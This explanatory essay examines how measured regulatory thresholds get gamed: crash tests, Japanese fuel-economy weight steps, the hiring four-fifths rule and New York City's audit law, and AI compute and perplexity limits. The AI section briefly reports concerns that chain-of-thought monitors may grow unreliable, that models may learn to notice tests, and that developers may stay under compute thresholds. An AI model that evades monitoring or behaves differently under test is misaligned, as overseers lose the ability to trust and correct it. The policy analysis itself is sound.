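Four of the seven SUVs had a clearly weaker passenger side. The Encore was equally strong on both sides and lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. Cars are also never perfectly symmetrical, because the supports for the pedals and steering wheel can strengthen the driver's side. The "one in seven" figure therefore somewhat overstates how many manufacturers reinforced only the side that IIHS tested.

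IIHS also ran an older test, in which 40 percent of the car's width hits the barrier, on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V. Both performed well enough for a good rating. Manufacturers sell many models in countries where the driver sits on the right, and testers there crash that side. No other organization ran the corner test, so manufacturers had no similar reason to strengthen both sides for it.

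IIHS itself had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. That was sensible, because every car has a driver and many have no passenger. The results show that many passengers missed out on the improvement, not that they became less safe. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the US in 2014.

In 2017 IIHS began rating the passenger side. *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) reports that none of the midsize cars in the first group had a poor or marginal structure. IIHS also required a good or acceptable passenger-side rating for its top 2018 award. In April 2018, FenderBender (2018) reported that five of another seven small SUVs had earned a good rating. Two months later, six of eight midsize SUVs were rated good or acceptable, though FenderBender described a structural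 collapse and an airbag that failed to open in that group.

These were mostly different models from the seven in 2016, so the comparison is rough. But manufacturers probably did respond to the warning or the new rating, because so many of these models did well on the passenger side.

The same thing happened with the back seat. *Revised Crash Test Highlights SUVs’ Lagging Rear Passenger Protection* reports that only two of 15 small SUVs earned a good rating when IIHS added a rear passenger to its older test, which it had run since 1995.

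### Heavier cars for easier targets

Japan's fuel-economy rules gave manufacturers a reason to make some cars heavier rather than more efficient, because heavier cars have easier targets. Under the rules in force until 2008, a car just below 1,520 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometers per liter, while a car at 1,520 had a target of 10.5. A manufacturer's fleet had to meet the average of its cars' targets, so adding a few kilograms to a model just below the threshold made compliance easier.

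Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for bunching among all versions of new cars on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They found 3.75 times as many versions at 1,520 kilograms as they would have expected without the threshold. They estimate that the policy led manufacturers to make 10 percent of vehicles heavier, by 110 kilograms on average.

When the government introduced new weight steps in 2009, the clusters moved to them. It is therefore very unlikely that the clusters arose because manufacturers preferred certain round numbers or because popular engines happened to produce those weights.

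Extra weight makes a car burn more fuel, which works against the purpose of the rule. It also makes the car more dangerous to people outside it. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate the cost of the added weight at $1 billion a year, based mainly on deaths in crashes.

The new steps were about half as wide as the old ones, and the estimated weight gain was between 50 and 70 kilograms at most of the new steps. Narrower steps probably reduce the distortion, since manufacturers can add less weight to reach the next one. But part of the drop in estimated weight gain comes from the method. Ito and Sallee assume that each extra car at a threshold came from the step just below it, so their estimate can't exceed the width of that step.

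There is a reasonable argument for giving heavy cars easier targets. Making a large car as efficient as a small one can be very expensive, so a single target would require some manufacturers to spend far more than others for each liter of fuel they save. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, weight-based targets do better than a single target that every car has to meet, but a single target works better still if manufacturers that beat it can sell credits to those that fall short. Trading also lets manufacturers with higher costs make fewer of the improvements, and nobody can earn a credit by making a car heavier.

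## Hiring software: the four-fifths rule and New York City's bias audits

Since 1978, US federal agencies have compared the rates at which an employer selects applicants from different groups. If a group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat that as evidence that the employer's methods put that group at a disadvantage. A car that exceeds its emissions limit can't be sold, but falling below four-fifths doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, and meeting the threshold doesn't rule it out. Even so, some hiring software vendors have adjusted their products to meet it, and New York City requires employers to publish their ratios.

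### What the rule says

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban can cover requirements that look neutral. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither had much to do with performing the job well. Lawyers call the disproportionate effect of a neutral requirement disparate impact or adverse impact.

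Congress wrote the three steps of a disparate-impact lawsuit into Title VII in 1991. First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

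The four-fifths rule concerns only the first step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978 by four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies "generally" regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and "generally" don't if it is above.

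The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* gives the example of an employer that hires 60 percent of white applicants, 51 percent of Black applicants, 48 percent of Hispanic applicants and 45 percent of American Indian applicants. Dividing each of the other rates by 60 gives impact ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Only the ratio for American Indians indicates adverse impact.

An employer that passes has an advantage, because the Guidelines require it to validate its selection methods only if there is adverse impact. Validating a method means showing evidence that it predicts or reflects job performance. This can be a lot of work, since the Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for one common type of study.

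A related provision, called the "bottom line," comes closest to a true safe harbor. If the whole selection process for a job has no adverse impact, the agencies will usually take no action over the individual tests within it. But the provision only describes how the agencies use their discretion, and it doesn't bind workers who sue. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a good overall result doesn't excuse a test within the process that screens out one group.

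### Why passing isn't proof

The agencies call four-fifths a "rule of thumb," and the EEOC denies that the rule allows employers up to 20 percent discrimination. In one EEOC example, rejecting everyone with an arrest record would exclude 10 percent of Hispanic applicants and 4 percent of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates are 90 and 96 percent, so the ratio is 0.94 and the employer passes easily. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the agencies said they would treat this as adverse impact.

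The ratio is therefore a weak test of any screen that most people pass. If software passes 96 percent of one group, it can reject another group at almost six times the rate and still meet the four-fifths rule. An employer can raise the ratio at that stage by lowering the passing score for everyone and doing most of the selection later.

The rule can also raise a false alarm. The EEOC describes an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20 percent) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15 percent), a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the rates would be 20 percent for Black applicants and 18.75 percent for white applicants. The agencies don't assume adverse impact from numbers this small unless the pattern continues over time.

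A test of statistical significance handles this problem better. It asks how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if both groups had the same underlying chance of selection. For groups of n₁ and n₂ applicants with selection rates p₁ and p₂, and an overall rate p, a common version calculates

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

By convention, a gap is significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time, which means a z of about 2 or more. The table shows how the two tests can disagree.

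| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 and 45 percent | 0.75 | 0.9 | Adverse impact | Not significant |
| 200 | 60 and 45 percent | 0.75 | 3.0 | Adverse impact | Significant |
| 10,000 | 60 and 57 percent | 0.95 | 4.3 | No adverse impact | Significant |

The agencies chose the ratio as their main test because even a large real difference is unlikely to be statistically significant in a small sample. In a large sample, gaps too small to matter much can be statistically significant. The Guidelines therefore say that a gap within the four-fifths limit can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

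Hiring software can screen thousands of people, and the ratio alone is least adequate for the tools that screen the most applicants. *Select Issues* (2023), the EEOC's guidance on these tools, warned that the agency might not consider a passing ratio enough to show that a tool was lawful. It suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had relied on the four-fifths rule or on a standard such as statistical significance, which courts often use. An employer could still be liable if the vendor's assurance was wrong.

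### How vendors used the ratio

Despite these warnings, the ratio is a convenient target. *Adverse Impact and the Four-Fifths Rule*, a guide from the hiring-test vendor Prevue HR, calls the ratio the most common way to evaluate adverse impact.

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined the websites of 18 vendors whose software assessed applicants through questions, games or video interviews. Fifteen vendors mentioned bias, adverse impact or compliance, and three cited the four-fifths rule. But 13 of the 18 gave no information about validation, including two of the three that cited the rule. The third offered a small case study.

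This was public marketing material from April 2019, and some vendors may have done more in private. Still, the pattern fits the Guidelines, which don't require evidence that a tool works unless it has an adverse impact.

Some vendors also adjusted their models to meet the ratio. As Raghavan and colleagues describe it, a vendor would train a model and compare the pass rates of different groups. If the ratio was below four-fifths, the vendor would remove the inputs that contributed most to the gap and train the model again.

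That can be an improvement, particularly if those inputs had little to do with the job. The EEOC's 2023 guidance noted that developing a tool may produce several versions that work about equally well, and that an employer could be liable for not adopting a less discriminatory one. But the four-fifths rule gives a vendor no reason to raise its ratio from 0.81 to 0.95. A model that passes on the vendor's data may also fail at a particular employer, whose applicants are different. Vendors generally keep their models and data private, so researchers can't easily check for bunching just above 0.8, as economists did with mortgages.

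### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio measures only the difference in outcomes between groups, not whether the tool identifies people who can do the job. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large sample, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants in every group.

The ratio also covers only people who apply. Suppose 100 men and 100 women would have applied for a job, but the advertisement puts off 60 of the women. If the employer selects half of each group, it selects 50 men and 20 women, with a perfect ratio of 1. An employer that recruits widely among women may also attract more applicants without the right experience, which lowers its ratio. The Guidelines make exceptions for both situations, but the ratio alone doesn't reveal them.

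Comparisons by race and by sex can also hide a disadvantage for people who belong to two groups. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and the employer selects 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. Women's overall selection rate is 91 percent of men's, and Black applicants' rate is 91 percent of white applicants', so the employer passes both comparisons. But the rate for Black women is only two-thirds of the rate for white women or Black men. In its original answers, the EEOC said employers did not have to compare these subgroups, because a procedure with no impact by race or sex was unlikely to have one on a combination of them. In its 2023 guidance, the EEOC said the law covers combinations, such as Asian women.

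### New York City's duty to publish

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 5, 2023, goes further in some respects. It applies to employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

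The city law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.4 can keep using the tool under that law if it publishes the figure. A good result also doesn't protect the employer from a discrimination lawsuit. Some states, by contrast, have considered shielding AI developers from liability if they meet stated conditions.

There is a good case for this design. Without a legal limit at 0.8, employers have less reason to stop improving a tool once it reaches that ratio, and applicants can compare employers across the whole range. But people still read the results in light of the four-fifths rule. A published ratio of 0.6 gives a worker's lawyer a reason to investigate, so employers with low ratios have a strong incentive not to publish.

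The published ratio also depends heavily on choices that may not be obvious from the audit summary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. For tools that give scores, the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and half of each group score above the median, the ratio is 1. It is still 1 if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants and 75 of them are men, even though women's chance of an interview is then a third of men's.

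Combining data from different jobs can be just as misleading. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticizes the city's guidance for using an example that appears to merge data across positions and even employers. The made-up figures below show the problem.

| Job | Women who pass | Men who pass | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 144 of 240 (60 percent) | 128 of 160 (80 percent) | 0.75 |
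| Office | 24 of 160 (15 percent) | 48 of 240 (20 percent) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs combined | 168 of 400 (42 percent) | 176 of 400 (44 percent) | 0.95 |

Women's selection rate is below four-fifths of men's for each job, but the combined ratio looks excellent because more women applied for the job that most applicants get. A vendor with many clients could publish the combined figure without being dishonest.

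The audits cover only race and sex. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a tutoring company that settled a lawsuit in which the EEOC claimed its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An audit under the city law wouldn't test for age bias. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also say the law has problems with demographic inclusiveness and data reliability. They work for an auditing company that built software for these audits, so they know the requirements well but have a commercial interest in broader ones.

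### How many employers published

Very few employers seem to have published audits. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found five companies' results in the first weeks after enforcement began, helped by tips from lawyers and auditors.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports a much larger search, in which 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 percent, and notices to applicants from 13. Some of the other 373 may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers make that decision themselves without having to publish it. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance."

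Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Perhaps the tools treated groups similarly, or perhaps vendors had adjusted them to pass. Employers with worse results may also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't cover it. Selective publication seems likely to explain at least part of the pattern, since employers have so much freedom to decide whether they are covered. But a sample of 18 employers is too small to confirm this, and nobody outside the companies can see the unpublished results.

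Weak enforcement made it easier not to publish audit results. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). That is probably much less than an audit costs, let alone a discrimination lawsuit that uses the audit as evidence.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective." According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance that the department had missed, while the department had found one.

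Those 17 are possible violations, and one company could account for more than one of them, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. But they suggest that a regulator could have found many more problems just by checking what companies had published and what was missing.

The agency also did little to look for violations unless someone complained. Relying on complaints is a poor fit for this law, because applicants may never learn that software rejected them. Even those who suspected it could have trouble complaining. N'dure reports the audit's finding that 75 percent of test calls about these tools to 311, the city's information line, went wrong. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say the agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. More inspections would help, but they wouldn't solve the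 problem of scope unless employers also had to explain why they considered a tool exempt.

### Federal policy in 2026

While New York was promising stricter enforcement, the federal government was abandoning the policy behind the four-fifths rule. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy," which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. According to the order, as quoted by the Justice Department, disparate-impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. In December 2025 the department removed disparate impact from its own regulations under Title VI, which covers organizations that receive federal money.

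The biggest challenge to the Guidelines came on June 9, 2026, from the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main argument is that employers will protect themselves by making decisions based on race, because almost every hiring method affects some group differently and proving that a method is valid is expensive.

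The office cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better, and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself illegal discrimination, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a lawsuit. The office's reasoning could create legal problems for vendors too, because the office considers even a race-neutral change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

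The worry about incentives is reasonable, and it applies to any measured target. An employer just below four-fifths can reach the threshold by hiring one or two people because of their race, but it can also do so by dropping a requirement unrelated to the job, as the Supreme Court wanted Duke Power to do. How often employers choose each response is an empirical question, but the opinion relies mostly on court cases and legal scholarship to answer it.

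The office would keep disparate impact but make it much harder to prove. It would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar methods are job-related, and an employer would only have to show that a method reasonably serves a valid business purpose. The worker would have to prove that the method caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative existed. Under this reading, a ratio of 0.75 would rarely lead to liability by itself. But courts don't have to accept this reading, and Congress put both disparate impact and the business-necessity defense in the statute.

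Agencies have acted quickly on the new policy. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations in a rule that took effect on July 31. The Labor Department canceled several regulations effective October 26, including its version of the four-fifths rule for federal contractors, in OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*.

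The EEOC planned to rescind its own version in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). That was a target date, and there was no final rule when the plan came out in July. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. In October the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026). The EEOC had used arrest records as its example of a method that could pass the four-fifths rule and still have an adverse impact.

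Regulators may soon have less data as well. Since 1966, larger employers have had to report how many men, women and members of each racial and ethnic group they employ in each job category. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) describes the EEOC's 2–1 vote in July to propose ending these reports. The reports cover current employees, so they can't show an employer's selection rates, but they can show where a closer look might be worthwhile.

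Rescinding the Guidelines wouldn't change Title VII, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact cases. The National Law Review argues that employers would lose a "validation safe harbor," because courts have long accepted the Guidelines' methods for showing that a test is job-related. Rescission is intended to reduce the burden on employers, but although it would cut their paperwork, it would also leave them less certain about how to defend a test in court.

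New York employers would still have to publish impact ratios, because the city's rules define the ratio without relying on the federal Guidelines.

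## Limits on AI training compute and perplexity

New York City's audits measure how hiring software treats applicants. The main laws on the most powerful AI models start from training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, which is much less directly related to harm. The EU, California and New York State all use it to decide who has extra safety duties. In November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that AI developers also agree on their own limits, based on how well their models predict text.

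### Counting the arithmetic

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, making the prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) is therefore roughly

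C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, helped make this estimate standard. Kaplan and McCandlish later co-founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and both have joined the 2026 debate over limits.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^25. If a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and the developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, 10,000 chips would finish the training in 29 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, this would cost about $14 million.

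A developer can do this calculation before training starts, which is a large part of its appeal to lawmakers. But the formula covers only pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from text. Developers now also use a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks and training strengthens the behavior that worked. In many models, only some of the parameters are active for each token, so N should count only those. As with debt-to-income ratios, people can agree on a compute threshold and still disagree about what counts toward it.

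### The EU's presumption and the American lines

The EU's AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose AI model basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to judge, so the Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

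The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. At the same time, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It might show, for instance, that training went badly and the model performs far below the best ones. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the extra duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. It considers factors including the model's size, test results and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users there. The Act can therefore correct both errors that a proxy makes, but only if somebody notices the error and argues the case.

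California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that releases a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines partly by casualties and dollar damage. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then revised it to follow California's law closely, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. It takes effect in January 2027.

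California's threshold is more rigid than the EU's because developers can't rebut it and regulators can't extend it to smaller models that look dangerous. The table shows how four hypothetical developers would fare.

| Developer's revenue and model's training compute | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion, 2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Transparency report, incident reports and risk plan |
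| $50 million, 2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Transparency report and incident reports |
| $2 billion, 8 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | Nothing to report for this model |
| $50 million, 8 × 10^24 | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates the model | Nothing to report for this model |

The revenue condition is meant to spare small developers a fixed cost that a large one would hardly notice. It has little to do with danger, since a small company's model can do as much damage as a large company's. Few companies are likely to be in the second row, because by the arithmetic above, a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations would cost about $280 million. That is more than five times the company's yearly revenue, so investors would have to pay for most of the run.

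### What a developer below the line gains

A developer that trains a model with fewer than 10^26 operations knows in advance that California can't fine it for failing to publish a transparency report on that model. In that one respect, the threshold works like a safe harbor. Otherwise it only sets the law's scope, and a person injured by the model can still sue the developer for negligence. The developer could hardly defend itself by showing that it used only 8 × 10^25 operations, because the amount of computation has no bearing on whether it took reasonable care.

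In the EU, a provider whose model was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations has even less certainty, because the Commission may later designate the model as one with systemic risk. Until it does, the provider has none of the systemic-risk duties.

The AI Act does have something closer to a real safe harbor, which is an approved code of practice. Any provider of a general-purpose model can rely on the code to show that it is meeting its basic duties, and a provider of a systemic-risk model can also rely on it for its extra duties. Providers may instead show compliance in another way. The code's conditions are mostly procedures, such as documenting each model or, for systemic-risk models, writing a safety framework, so this safe harbor is not quantitative.

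### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds usually defend them as an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics prepared at the governor's request, found compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on a model's cost, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, similarly accepts compute as a "pre-screen" but considers it insufficient on its own.

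A hypothetical example shows why a filter is attractive. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, 10 of them are dangerous, and a thorough evaluation costs $1 million per model. Testing every model would cost $1 billion. If a compute threshold selects 40 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones, testing them costs $40 million and misses one dangerous model. The filter works this well only if compute and danger stay closely connected. If the threshold later selects 100 models, including only 5 of the dangerous ones, testing costs $100 million and misses the other 5.

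The connection between training compute and capability may be weakening. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that more of a model's capability now comes from inference, the computation it does when people use it. A model can write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times. Say a model solves a certain kind of problem in 2 percent of attempts, and a computer can check the answers. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is about 87 percent. For the model with 100 billion parameters, 100 attempts of 50,000 tokens each would take about 10^18 operations, a ten-millionth of what its training took. These attempts don't add to the model's training compute, so they don't change its legal status.

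According to Ansari, a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute when answering. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the ratio surely varies between tasks. Substituting inference compute for training compute works much better for mathematics and code, where a computer can often check an answer, than for questions with no clear solution. Still, none of the three threshold regimes in Ansari's survey (the EU's, a revoked US executive order with a 10^26 threshold, and Britain's emerging voluntary code) attaches duties to inference. Ansari also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways a developer could reach similar capabilities while keeping training compute below a threshold.

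Regulating inference directly would be harder. Training a large model takes weeks in a few data centers, while people send requests to finished models constantly and from everywhere. Ansari rates 20 possible mechanisms, such as monitoring use and verifying which model is running, and finds that the technology for 15 is already in commercial use. However, Ansari rates none of them as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Checking individual requests also raises privacy problems that counting training operations doesn't.

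### Too low and too high at the same time

By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 floating-point operations, relying largely on its own estimates because developers seldom publish their training compute. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass this threshold in the coming months. The threshold dates from 2023, when very few models were near it.

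The Commission can change the threshold on its own through a delegated act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on local companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. By April 2026 it had not committed to an update, although its enforcement powers were due to begin that August. Ansari's September 2026 survey lists the 10^25 threshold as in force.

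In the US, the pressure is to lower the threshold. On December 4, 2026, McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some took considerably less. The models below 10^26 included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and a reply there points out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded 10^26. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that a 10^26 threshold can miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

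McCandlish expects the stricter rule to hurt Anthropic more than its competitors, though a company that asks for such a rule may hope for the opposite. His reason is that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than others and so has more models between the two lines. Outsiders can't check this because other developers keep their figures secret. But the disclosure undermines outside estimates of training compute. McCandlish said people had generally overestimated the compute Claude models needed, so counts like Epoch AI's may include some models that never crossed the line.

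European governments find a threshold of 10^25 operations too low, while Anthropic finds 10^26 too high. Both complaints can be right, because a fixed threshold gets worse in two ways over time. Chips get cheaper, so ordinary companies cross it with models that are far from the best. Training methods also improve, so the best developers need less compute for the same result. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below both thresholds. Raising the threshold fixes the first problem but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse. The EU's power to exempt and designate individual models is better than either change, provided the Commission uses it.

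### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

A measure that fell as models improved, whatever the source of the improvement, would avoid some of these problems. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as such a measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, and that most other techniques only harness that intelligence. On this view, progress in prediction is what should be tracked, and perplexity is the standard measure of it.

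Suppose a text has n tokens, and the model gives probability p₁ to the token that actually comes first, p₂ to the one that comes second, and so on. Its average loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

and its perplexity is e^L. Lower is better. If a model gives the right token probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent in a text of three tokens, L is 0.77 and the perplexity is 2.15. That means it was about as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing between a little more than two equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

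OpenAI published the loss L, which it calls log-perplexity, for 13 of its models on a sample of its own code that the models hadn't seen in training. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a range from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, from 2022, to below 0.8 for the newest models. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from 37 percent at 0.99 to 47 percent at 0.76. These differences look small compared with the large change in what the models can do.

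Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage, in which developers would commit to limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached "a certain concrete milestone." Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He expects these monitors to become less reliable as models improve, and expects models to get better at noticing tests. Developers would also agree on how to evaluate such models, and would try to find flaws in each safety argument by the time anyone first used the model.

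Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

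Neither post gives a number for the limit. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't propose that range as the limit. Altman and Brockman also don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

The proposal is closer to what Morse calls a sure shipwreck than to a safe harbor. A company that passed a limit too early would clearly break the agreement, but one that stayed below it would gain no legal protection and would still have to follow every other rule. Unlike the laws on training compute, the proposal would also forbid companies from crossing a limit without the agreed safeguards. California, for example, requires more paperwork when training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

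### The same loss and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's data, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and shares the aim of preventing recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors) without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because developers measure it before reinforcement learning.

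*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

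These examples are strong, and they come largely from OpenAI's own data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, TheZvi (2026) likewise concludes from this data that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training. A perplexity limit set in 2023 could have left most of that progress unrestricted.

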